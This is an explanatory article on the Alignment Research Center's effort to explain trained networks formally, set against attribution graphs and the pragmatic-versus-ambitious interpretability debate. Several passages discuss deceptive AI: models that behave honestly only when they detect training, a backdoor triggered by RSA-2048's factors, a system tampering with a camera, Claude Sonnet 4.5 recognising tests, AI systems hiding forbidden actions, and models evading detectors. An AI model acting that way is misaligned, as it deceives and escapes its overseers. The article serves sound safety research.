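Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step. This pattern is quite stable after a large input. Once it is fixed, each remaining step is a matrix multiplication, so these steps combine into one matrix for each pair of positions. The strongest growth factor of these matrices is between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number comes first, so they roughly preserve the signal or shrink it, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when the largest number comes second.

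This calculation gives the network's final activations when two numbers matter, but not its accuracy. When Keane set every number except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. The errors must therefore come from the eight smaller numbers, which the calculation leaves out. An estimate based on the calculation would presumably put the accuracy near 100%, which is 4.7 points too high. Sampling about 20 runs gives an equally good estimate.

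Keane's analysis is progress in understanding how the network finds the answer. The challenge also requires explaining when the network fails, which depends on how the eight smaller numbers interfere with the two largest. Many interpretability results would fall short in the same way, because they explain how a network succeeds at a task and treat its mistakes as noise.

### Whether anyone has met the challenge

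Nobody appears to have met the challenge by early December 2026, with or without the help of AI systems. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31 August, Hilton (2026) still called the models uninterpreted and presented matching sampling as a practical target on the way to complete understanding. However, the challenge has received little attention. The prize contest that the Alignment Research Center started in June uses networks with random weights, and the published work on the 432 weights is mostly comments by a few volunteers. The lack of a solution is therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than the centre's own failure, which followed a long effort by people who knew what they were looking for.

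Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on 62 algorithmic tasks and used a program to translate what the networks had learned into Python code. The program first converts a network into a machine with a finite number of states, then searches for a formula that describes how the machine moves between them. It solved 32 of the tasks, including 13 that the language model GPT-4 could not solve by writing code.

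The AlgZoo networks are a poor fit for this method because their neurons store quantities that vary continuously, such as a running maximum. Also, a program that always finds the second-largest number could not explain why the network is right only 95.3% of the time.

The Alignment Research Center expects a solution for this network to require combining the search for features with the symmetry arguments that worked for the smaller networks. It also expects an algorithm to find most of the solution, and regards its own analysis by hand as preparation.

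## Finding explanations of what training has built

Gradient descent found the 432 weights of the Alignment Research Center's unsolved network automatically. The centre believes a complete explanation of them exists, but neither its researchers nor the volunteers have found it. Even if a network with a trillion weights had an explanation, it would be of little use if nobody could find it.

### The cost of explaining and the cost of training

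In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the centre's plan as two bets. The first is that explanations exist. The second is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which he considers much riskier and gives less than even odds. His evidence is that mathematicians have found thousands of interesting patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complex behaviour, so he hopes it could also find the explanations, if researchers knew how to set up the search.

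The bet is about how fast the computation needed to explain a network grows compared with the computation needed to train it. Suppose that training a network takes N operations and explaining it takes N^1.1. The explanation then takes about 16 times as many operations as training if training took 10¹², and about 400 times as many if training took 10²⁶. A method that seems practical on small networks can therefore be useless on large ones. Christiano says the centre is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

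ARC's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into three steps: defining explanation formally, finding explanations of important behaviours, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation. The post gives some grounds for optimism about the definition and the checking, but it offers "no simple intuitive story" for finding explanations and calls this step the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

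Mathematics also supplies evidence against the bet. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect one to exist for every size divisible by four. Matolcsi reported in 2025 that the centre's researchers had looked for a simple argument for this and found none. Similarly, neural networks that add numbers modulo p are easy to train, but researchers argued for years about how they work. But those researchers worked largely by hand, and the bet is about an automated search that nobody has built yet.

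Christiano thinks the centre has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the centre's research obsolete. Matolcsi, who left the centre because he became sceptical of the plan, thinks the chance is roughly zero.

### Searching for small circuits

Complexity theory can show that some searches have no efficient general method. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies it to the search for circuits in MLPs. In the simplest version, we are given a network, one input and a size limit u. We must find a circuit of at most u neurons that still produces the network's output for that input when all the other neurons are switched off, or report that none exists.

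We can easily check a proposed circuit by running it, but finding one could mean searching a huge number of candidates. A network with 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10²³ different sets of ten neurons. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this search problem is NP-complete, so a method that solved it efficiently for every network could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. Most theorists think that is impossible, and the results in the table assume they are right.

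| What we want to find in an MLP | Efficient method for every network? |
|---|---|
| At most u neurons that reproduce the output for one input | No |
| At most u neurons that reproduce the output for every input | No |
| At most u neurons that change the output for one input when switched off | No |
| A circuit that works for one input, and one neuron it can't lose | Yes |
| Neurons that respond to every input on one list and none on another | Yes |

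The search remains hard even if we restrict it to networks with few layers, or accept a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one or a method that occasionally fails. Finding a circuit that works on every input is harder still, since even checking a candidate may require going through all the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail elsewhere.

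The fourth problem in the table is easy because each test halves the search. The whole network works, and a network with every neuron switched off presumably doesn't, so if we switch neurons off in order down a list, at some point removing one more breaks the circuit that remains. To find that point, we first switch off half the list. If the remaining circuit still works, we switch off more neurons, and otherwise we switch off fewer. For a million neurons, about 20 tests locate a neuron whose removal breaks the circuit. But the circuit may still contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that contribute nothing.

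Stronger guarantees take more tests. According to Hadad and colleagues, the number of tests needed to find a circuit from which no single component can be removed without breaking it can grow with the square of the number of components. For 1,000 components, this is about a million tests, and each can take a lot of computation if it requires proving that the circuit works over a range of inputs.

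These results rule out a method that finds small circuits in every possible network, but trained networks are a small and unusual subset of those. To prove that a problem is hard, theorists build networks that encode difficult puzzles, and training may never produce anything like them. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula is also NP-complete, but existing programs solve many of the cases that arise in practice. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the single-input circuit problems into this form so that those programs can be used on them. They accept that trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but they think the experimental results so far are evidence against this.

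The results also matter less for the Alignment Research Center's plan than for ordinary circuit research, because they are about finding small circuits, while the centre would accept an explanation as large as the network itself. They also assume that the searcher has only the finished network.

### Hidden mechanisms

Someone can deliberately make a finished network hard to explain. Cryptographers study obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can work out how. Winer of ARC writes that most cryptographers believe that a strong form, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. He describes it as hiding everything about a program except its input-output behaviour. The standard definition is weaker. It requires only that if two programs of the same length give the same output for every input, no efficient observer can tell which of them an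 obfuscated version came from.

Even this weaker guarantee is a serious problem for explaining a finished network. One program might add numbers modulo p with the clock algorithm, and another might look up the answers in a table. If we pad them to the same length and obfuscate both, no efficient method can determine which one used the clock. The original program and a record of the scrambling would still provide an explanation, but nobody can find it efficiently from the finished code alone.

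The centre proposes to find explanations by watching the network as it is trained. Multiplying two thousand-digit primes is easy, while recovering them from the product is far beyond what is now feasible, but someone who watched the multiplication could have written the primes down. Winer hopes that an explaining algorithm could do something similar. Each time training adds a fact to the network, such as a property of a chemical or a rule of thumb for Go, the algorithm would add it to the advice. The estimator could then use everything the network had learned, including facts no person knows.

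Ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble a network, so explaining most networks may not require watching their training. The centre wants to watch it as a protection because it is planning for networks that might deceive their developers. But the record of training is only a long list of weights and small changes to them. The multiplication example is easy because the primes are written out at the start, whereas nobody knows how to extract a new fact from a step of gradient descent.

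The plan also requires access from the first step of training. Matolcsi points out that a company might keep refining a model whose initial training finished years earlier. He thinks this could be fatal to the plan, and that the centre might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. The centre would also have to begin explaining the model while the model was still only learning to predict text. That explanation would have to be general enough to account for any behaviour that later training produced.

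A dangerous mechanism can also be hard to remove even when it is easy to see. In a post also called *Low probability estimation*, Matolcsi discusses a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. An explanation could include the check in full, because the model only has to multiply two numbers and compare the result with a third. But any distribution of inputs that people could construct today would give the right factors a negligible probability. The estimated probability of catastrophe would therefore be negligible too, so training the model to reduce it would have almost no effect. The centre acknowledges the problem and expects to need a more sophisticated method.

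### Compression as advice

The explaining algorithm also needs a format for its findings. One option is a list of the cumulants that matter most. But a layer of 1,000 neurons with a million incoming weights has about 41 billion fourth-order cumulants, even counting only those of four different neurons. The advice must not be much longer than the weights, so it can list only a tiny fraction of these cumulants, and the algorithm has to select which ones to include.

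ARC suggests that the advice could instead describe a probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. Before training, this is the bell curve from which the weights were drawn. Each step of gradient descent would add some structure to the distribution, and the estimator would treat the weights as a typical sample from it. This would turn a hard problem about one network into a problem about random networks of a certain kind, which ARC has more experience with.

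Two measures from the theory of computation make this idea more precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the size of the smallest program that produces it. A random string has a high complexity because the program must contain the string itself, yet "it's random" describes everything important about it. Sophistication measures only the part that isn't random. We look for a set S of strings, of which x is a typical member, such that

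(length of a program that specifies S) + log₂(number of strings in S) ≈ K(x).

The second term is the number of bits needed to pick x out of the set. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest program for which this works. The table gives three examples, each a million bits long.

| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Set S | Sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Very low | Only this string | Very low |
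| Flips of a fair coin | About 1,000,000 | Every string of this length | Very low |
| Flips of a coin that gives 1 a tenth of the time | About 469,000 | Every string with the same number of 1s | Very low |

Neither measure is useful for trained networks unless we limit the program's running time. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, without any training data. A short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed reproduces every weight, so AlphaZero is simple by both measures. But running the program means training the network again, and reading it reveals nothing about how AlphaZero chooses a move.

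With a strict time limit, the shortest program might be little more than a list of the weights. Winer suggests that the advice could be a series of programs between these extremes, each longer and faster than the one before. These programs would presumably contain the useful structure, such as general rules about board positions. He describes these ideas as half-baked.

ARC has already found a flaw in the simplest version. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose a network begins by applying such a function to its own weights and uses the results as the weights of its later layers. The results could be highly regular even though the original weights look random and no fast program can compress them. An estimator that treated the original weights as random would miss this regularity, so the advice would have to compress the results instead.

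### A network with one trained layer

The Alignment Research Center described its first serious attempt to explain trained weights in 2025. The network has two layers, the first with random weights and very many neurons. Gradient descent trains only the second layer, which combines those neurons into a single output. The task is to match sampling at estimating the average output over inputs that follow the bell curve, whatever the second layer's weights are. An explaining algorithm must also be able to produce the advice from the record of training, in time proportional to the record's length.

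Cumulant propagation doesn't work here, because the trained layer may amplify high-order cumulants of the neurons and cancel the low-order ones. The centre therefore studies f, the value that reaches the output before the final nonlinear function, and writes it as a polynomial in the network's inputs. With a single input x, for example, f might be

f(x) = a₁x + a₂(x² − 1).

The average of f is 0, its variance is a₁² + 2a₂² and its third cumulant is 6a₁²a₂ + 8a₂³. For a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.5, the variance is 1.5 and the third cumulant is 4. If the final function is a ReLU, the network's average output is 0.446. A bell curve with the same average and variance as f would give 0.489, and the difference is due to f's higher cumulants.

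With 100 inputs, a₁ becomes a list of 100 numbers, a₂ a table of 10,000 and a₃ a cube of a million. Together, these numbers make up the advice. If the first layer has a million neurons, the second has a million weights, so advice about as long as the list of those weights can hold all three. The centre believes that an algorithm can learn the numbers while gradient descent trains the network.

Using these numbers is harder. Each cumulant of f is an infinite sum of their products. If the first layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator can add up enough terms by brute force in the time allowed. Otherwise it needs an efficient way to calculate the large terms and recognise the negligible ones, which the centre had only partly worked out in 2025. Even a full solution would cover only what the centre calls a fairly narrow setting, since most networks have more layers, all of which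 are trained.

In 2026 Winer admitted that the centre did not fully understand even one non-trivial case of turning learned structure into advice. He said continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Facts that come from data

The board games and number problems have rules that people can write down, but language models learn from text about the world. Matolcsi uses the term "empirical regularities" for facts whose cause lies outside the network, such as "Obama" following "Barack", and thinks they are where the centre's plan is most likely to fail. The centre needs a principled reason to leave such facts unexplained while still requiring an explanation of a model's good behaviour.

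In 2025 the centre planned to have an algorithm search for explanations within a limited computing budget, rather than draw a strict line. A score would direct the search to the most important behaviour first. Matolcsi objects that nobody knew how to design such a score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. By most standards an explanation that included gravity would be better. But finding it would mean rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't contain, and the search could use up its budget before it reached any signs of deception.

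The centre usually answered that an explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi, who worked there for more than a year, says he never understood what this means. The meaning is especially unclear for a network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers, because such a network doesn't understand anything in the ordinary sense.

He also shows how the problem affects estimates of rare failures. Suppose an explanation reveals that a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each of these properties appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 prompts per trillion. If they always occur together, the rate is one in 5,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true rate depends on how people write, and the model's weights may contain no information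 about that.

Explanations that refer to goals can also fail to distinguish a system that does its task from one that fakes the result. We rely on such explanations when we expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves, even if we know nothing about the deliveries. An explanation of an AI system that works with people or other systems would probably need similar assumptions about competence and goals. Suppose the system's task is to guard a diamond that its owners watch through a camera. "The system is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the system protects the diamond or tampers with the camera.

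### Separating computation from data

In his 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano distinguishes computation from data. The centre now accepts unexplained regularities only in data from an unknown source, not in cases where the program, its inputs and its surroundings are fully specified.

He also thinks the search for explanations no longer needs a score for importance. The centre now wants one explanation of the whole network, about as long as its weights, instead of a separate one for each behaviour. It has to cover only the structure that training built. Everything else counts as unstructured detail, which the estimator can work out more accurately given more time. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need about n more bits of advice.

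For data, the plan is to learn facts by how well they predict, and then to derive the network's behaviour from them. One such fact could be that a calculator gives accurate results. Christiano concedes that somebody still has to decide which facts to learn, and he wants roughly those the network has learned. Because the network learns by reducing its loss, he argues that learning everything about its surroundings needed to predict that loss would capture at least everything the network could have learned about them. The search could then presumably find separate facts about apples and the Moon and leave out gravity, if those facts were enough to predict the loss.

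This means learning about the data by observation, which ARC refuses to do for networks. ARC's Winer defends the difference by arguing that training has optimised a network's weights to look good to us, and possibly to mislead us, while natural data has not been optimised to mislead anyone. He notes that this doesn't hold if somebody has deliberately poisoned the data.

A simple example shows how the two kinds of reasoning could work together. Suppose an input follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 and an unknown average, which is really 0. A detector outputs 1 when the input is above 3, which happens about once in 740 cases. With 1,000 observed inputs, counting how often the detector outputs 1 gives a typical error of 86% of the true rate. If we instead use those inputs to estimate the curve's average, then calculate the rate from the detector's rule, the typical error is about 10% of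 the true rate. But the calculation assumes a bell curve. If extreme inputs are more common than a bell curve implies, the estimate can be badly wrong, and with real data nobody knows the right curve beforehand.

Matolcsi thanked Christiano for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail, so it is unclear whether the new plan would have satisfied him.

### A lost queen and a model that seems honest

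Christiano no longer wants to accept the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. He wants to derive it from the rules and the two players' weights, showing, for example, that a model is 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen. If its chance of winning was 50% before, it falls to 1.9%. Measuring that 1.9% to within a tenth of its value would take about 5,000 games. A successful explanation would have to be as accurate while using less computation than playing those games.

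The example also shows a limit on what can be computed from the model's weights. If the opponents are people on a website, some of them may stop concentrating once they have won a queen. No analysis of the weights could reveal this, so the estimator would have to learn it from past games. If both players are networks, the estimator should not need past games, but the centre is far from building one that can do without them. Christiano expects a chess network to be about as hard to explain as a language model, apart from the problem of unknown data.

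The more important case is a model that gives true answers throughout its training. It may be honest, or it may tell the truth only when it detects that it is in training. The danger is that the search for explanations would stop at "this model's answers are true", treating it as a fact about the data.

Christiano replies that the search would prefer simpler facts. A tiny part of a model's weights is enough to record that "Obama" follows "Barack". To treat the model's good behaviour as a fact about the data, we would have to suppose that the world produces only prompts on which this particular model behaves well. Stating that hypothesis requires describing the model, so it is about as complicated as the model, and no reasonable learning method would adopt it. The search would instead have to derive the true answers from the model's internal steps, and if one of those steps detects training,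 it would become part of the explanation. The estimator could then predict what happens when the model no longer detects training.

This argument works best for answers that the model itself produces. In the text that a model learns to predict, people usually answer this kind of question correctly. That is a simple and legitimate fact about the data, and it explains many true answers. Any difference between honesty and the appearance of honesty might then come from later training, which may change the weights only slightly.

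A mechanism that stays inactive throughout training is harder to catch. It contributes nothing to the true answers, so an explanation of those answers can leave it out. A similar objection in the 2025 discussion of Matolcsi's criticisms was that the search would have to spend effort explaining a model's scheming even when the scheming did not affect its performance. Christiano's new plan requires an account of everything the model has learned, which should include inactive mechanisms. But the centre does not yet have a method for producing such an account, even for its smallest unsolved networks. Christiano says the centre could test its approach to data fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

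## How the aim relates to interpretability as practised

The Alignment Research Center has not yet explained a network with 432 weights, while most interpretability researchers work on language models with billions. They can do this because they want only a partial account of the model and don't try to estimate how often its answers will be right.

### Tracing a single answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced one of the most developed methods, attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows the steps a language model takes to produce its next word for one prompt. To build these graphs, the researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of latents, only a few of which are active at once. Each latent takes input from the activations at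 one layer and adds to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, had 30 million latents, of which an average of 235 were active for each word or word fragment.

The graph connects the words of the prompt to the active latents, and the latents to one another and to the possible next words. The connection from latent s to latent t has strength

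A(s → t) = a(s)·w(s → t),

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s → t) is the effect of one unit of that activation on t's input. To make these effects add up exactly, Ameisen and colleagues keep each attention head fixed on the words it attended to in the model's own run. They also add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The graph then gives exactly the model's output, but this is no evidence that the graph is right, because error nodes would correct a useless dictionary just as well.

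*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers Austin. In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to favour Austin. A direct path from Dallas to Austin also contributes. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents from a similar question about Oakland, Haiku answered Sacramento. Because they made this change in Haiku itself, the result is good evidence that Haiku uses the state as an intermediate step.

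The graphs were less exact for arithmetic. For 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit of the sum and others its approximate size, which broadly agrees with the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91.

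### How much of the computation the graphs cover

Without the error nodes, the transcoder often gives a different answer from the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next word stayed the same for 50% of the test prompts. They tested only prompts that the model completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Using the transcoder to estimate the model's accuracy on these prompts would therefore give about 50% instead of 100%. The two would presumably agree more often on easier text.

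Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from words and latents, with more weight on nodes that affect the output most. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts from the prompt's words rather than error nodes. One example graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

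The replacement score is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If errors supply 20% of the input at every step, then after two steps 64% of the influence comes from the prompt, and after three steps 51% does. Cross-layer latents help by shortening the paths. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness for the same prompt was almost as high, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37.

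Neither score measures what the graph leaves out by holding attention patterns fixed. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt". The graph shows that Haiku continues with "Sally" because that name appeared earlier, but not why the attention heads attended to it. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. It omits the step that identifies 1945 as the right year, and a graph could get a perfect score without that step.

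Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graphs' predictions with the effects of changing activations in the real model. The predictions matched reasonably well one layer after a change, but the errors grew over later layers, as they do in compact proofs and cumulant propagation. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in the successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

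*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain why attention heads attend where they do. Several of Anthropic's methods from 2026 instead read what a model represents, without tracing how the model computes it. In a May paper listed in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team trained Claude to describe its own internal states in words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens, which uses one matrix per layer to convert activations into a list of concepts. The list can be useful, but it doesn't show what later layers will do with the concepts.

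### What an estimate of accuracy would need

An attribution graph describes one run of the model, so it can't predict accuracy on prompts that nobody has tried. Drawing graphs for 10,000 prompts and counting the right answers would just be sampling with extra work. To estimate accuracy from the model's structure, researchers would need:

- connections between latents that hold for every prompt;
- a rule for where each attention head attends;
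- an account of which latents tend to be active together;
- an estimate of the typical effect of the errors.

Ameisen and colleagues have made a start on the first item. The direct connection V between two latents does not depend on the prompt, but many strong connections link latents that are never active together, and these have no effect. To filter them out, the researchers multiply V by

(average of a(s)·a(t)) / (average of a(t)).

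These averages come from running the model, whereas a mechanistic estimate would have to derive them. The correction can also remove connections that matter. In Haiku, latents for familiar people and facts suppress latents for "can't answer". If the suppression always works, the two kinds of latent are never active together and the corrected connection is zero. Yet this connection helps determine whether Haiku attempts an answer, so an estimate of Haiku's accuracy would have to include it.

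Latents could still be a good starting point for formal explanations, because they can be used to identify which correlations the advice should track. The crosscoder-based proofs already combine the two.

Formal methods could in turn provide a test of completeness that doesn't depend on the graph's own scores. If an account of how Haiku answers multiple-choice questions is complete, an algorithm should be able to use it to estimate how often Haiku gets them right, including in formats nobody has tested. An account that left out how the model recognises the right option would fail this test, however high its completeness score. But a bad estimate would not show which part was missing, so researchers would still need to experiment on the model to find it.

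### Rare outputs in small language models

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton at the Alignment Research Center tried this kind of estimate on transformer language models with one, two and four layers and roughly a million weights. The inputs were random strings of words, with each word drawn independently. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's top choice for the next word was one particular word, such as "tree". Hilton describes the work in *Low probability estimation*.

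Wu and Hilton picked words with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and measured the true rates with about a billion runs. Each method could use only as much computation as roughly 100,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually find no examples.

Their best method based on the model's internals, quadratic logit decomposition, still ran the model on random inputs. It split the activations of the final hidden layer into two parts, one along a single direction and one containing the rest. It then treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part. Suppose an output occurs only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme in one run out of 10,000. A sample of 100,000 runs contains about ten extreme values of each part but almost certainly no run where both are extreme. Combining all the parts gives ten billion pairs, and both parts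 are extreme in about 100 of them, so the estimated probability of the output is one in 100 million. A sorting method avoided the need to check the pairs one by one.

This estimate is right if the two parts are independent. Wu and Hilton ensured only that the parts were uncorrelated in the sample, which is a weaker condition.

The main competitor was importance sampling, which chooses inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for that bias. For example, if a word appears ten times as often as it should, each input containing it counts a tenth as much. Two versions of this method gave the best results, followed by quadratic logit decomposition. Plain sampling and fitting a bell curve did worst. The bell curve failed because it described typical activations well but not the extreme ones that mattered.

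The trial showed that presuming independence can improve on plain sampling, but it was a weak test of mechanistic estimation because the method used only the last hidden layer and estimated the distribution of its activations from samples. Hilton said he hoped for methods that make much more use of the intermediate layers. He also expects searches for suitable inputs to fail in the worst case, such as when a model misbehaves only if a one-way function of its input gives a particular result.

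The centre then turned to MLPs with random weights, where researchers can try to derive the distribution of activations at every layer instead of measuring it at the last one.

### The pragmatic position

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up on complete reverse engineering. Its post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), proposes judging research by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that track progress towards a safety goal. In a summary, Nanda says the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. He adds that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning.

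Their best example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in activation space associated with being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need a complete explanation of the model to do this. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years improving, did no better than this simple method.

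In an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2025, Nanda argued that even a 90% understanding of a model would help with testing, monitoring and incident investigation. He thinks models are too complex and messy for interpretability, or any other approach, to guarantee that they aren't deceptive. He mentioned that his paper *A Toy Model of Universality* needed two follow-ups to correct its errors, and that he still wasn't entirely sure about the latest account. But the example also supports formal standards, since attempts to write proofs helped expose those errors.

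The team is also wary of studying tiny networks, whose quirks may not carry over to the most advanced models. This is a serious objection to the centre's current work. But Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept any proxy task that tests a falsifiable prediction, as long as understanding the phenomenon would serve a safety goal. Matching sampling is a clear test of that kind, but the centre lacks evidence that success on small networks would carry over to large ones.

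Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had been sceptical for longer. In a comment on the post, he called the outcome entirely foreseeable and said he had left interpretability out of an earlier list of open problems in AI safety for this reason. He has argued elsewhere that a large network is probably too complex to reduce to an explanation a person could understand. That argument applies less to the centre's aim, because only an algorithm needs to be able to read the explanations it seeks.

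*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers such doubts by listing practical gains. For example, researchers discovered attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. This discovery led to better designs for another type of language model. But gains like this came from partial understanding, so they support the pragmatic position at least as much as the ambitious one.

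*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the use of proxy tasks because interpretability methods need extra resources but must compete on the same measures as methods that ignore a model's internals. It argues that researchers will then continue whatever work scores well, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better.

### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, defended the opposite view a few days after the DeepMind team's announcement. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. With a proper debugger, the programmer can see many wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks this fuller view matters most when two explanations predict the same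 behaviour, as they may if a model is scheming. He also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail, especially on models unlike today's.

Gao admits that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of interpretability. He takes this as a reason to start with weaker measures and tighten them gradually, with a fully interpretable GPT-1 (OpenAI's 2018 language model) as a possible milestone. A pragmatist could cite the same scores as evidence that the goal is out of reach.

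One reader replied that no person can hold all the details of a model in mind. Even answering one question completely would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. An algorithm could handle far more detail than a person, but the centre's explanations would still have to cover that hidden structure. Another reader pointed out that training a model against a partial detector encourages it to evade the detector. A fuller understanding might let developers correct the cause of the problem instead.

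Christiano's argument in *Returning to ARC* depends more on the weaknesses of other safety methods. He sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Many of them rely on training to generalise well or on people to recognise bad behaviour, so they could fail together. If they did, he expects that slowing AI development would gain months or years, and that people would spend most of that time on immediate threats. He therefore wants some researchers to prepare an alternative now.

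Christiano estimates that the centre has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals. It would have to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, extend the method to networks trained on real-world data, and produce estimates good enough to answer questions that sampling can't. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Allowing for the chance of failure, he expects the centre's work over the next few years to lower that risk by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

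These numbers are Christiano's personal judgement, and even if we accept them, they justify a small research group but not a safety plan that relies on the group succeeding. Christiano considers other ambitious interpretability research quite similar to the centre's but significantly less likely to work. He says that if the centre's approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

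### Changes of position in 2026

Gao had counted Anthropic's attribution graphs among the ambitious approaches. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term plan to understand networks fully. The team now concentrates on research that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new work on how models think at different levels of abstraction.

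Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to find out why. These are good reasons to put urgent work first, but they are not evidence that complete understanding is impossible.

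Other researchers became more optimistic about finding simple components. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire report that the neurons in a language model's MLPs are easier to describe and predict than most of the field had assumed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view by looking at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" for both. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

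If these findings hold for other models, researchers may be able to use neurons as components without training a separate dictionary. They would still have to work out how the neurons' effects combine.
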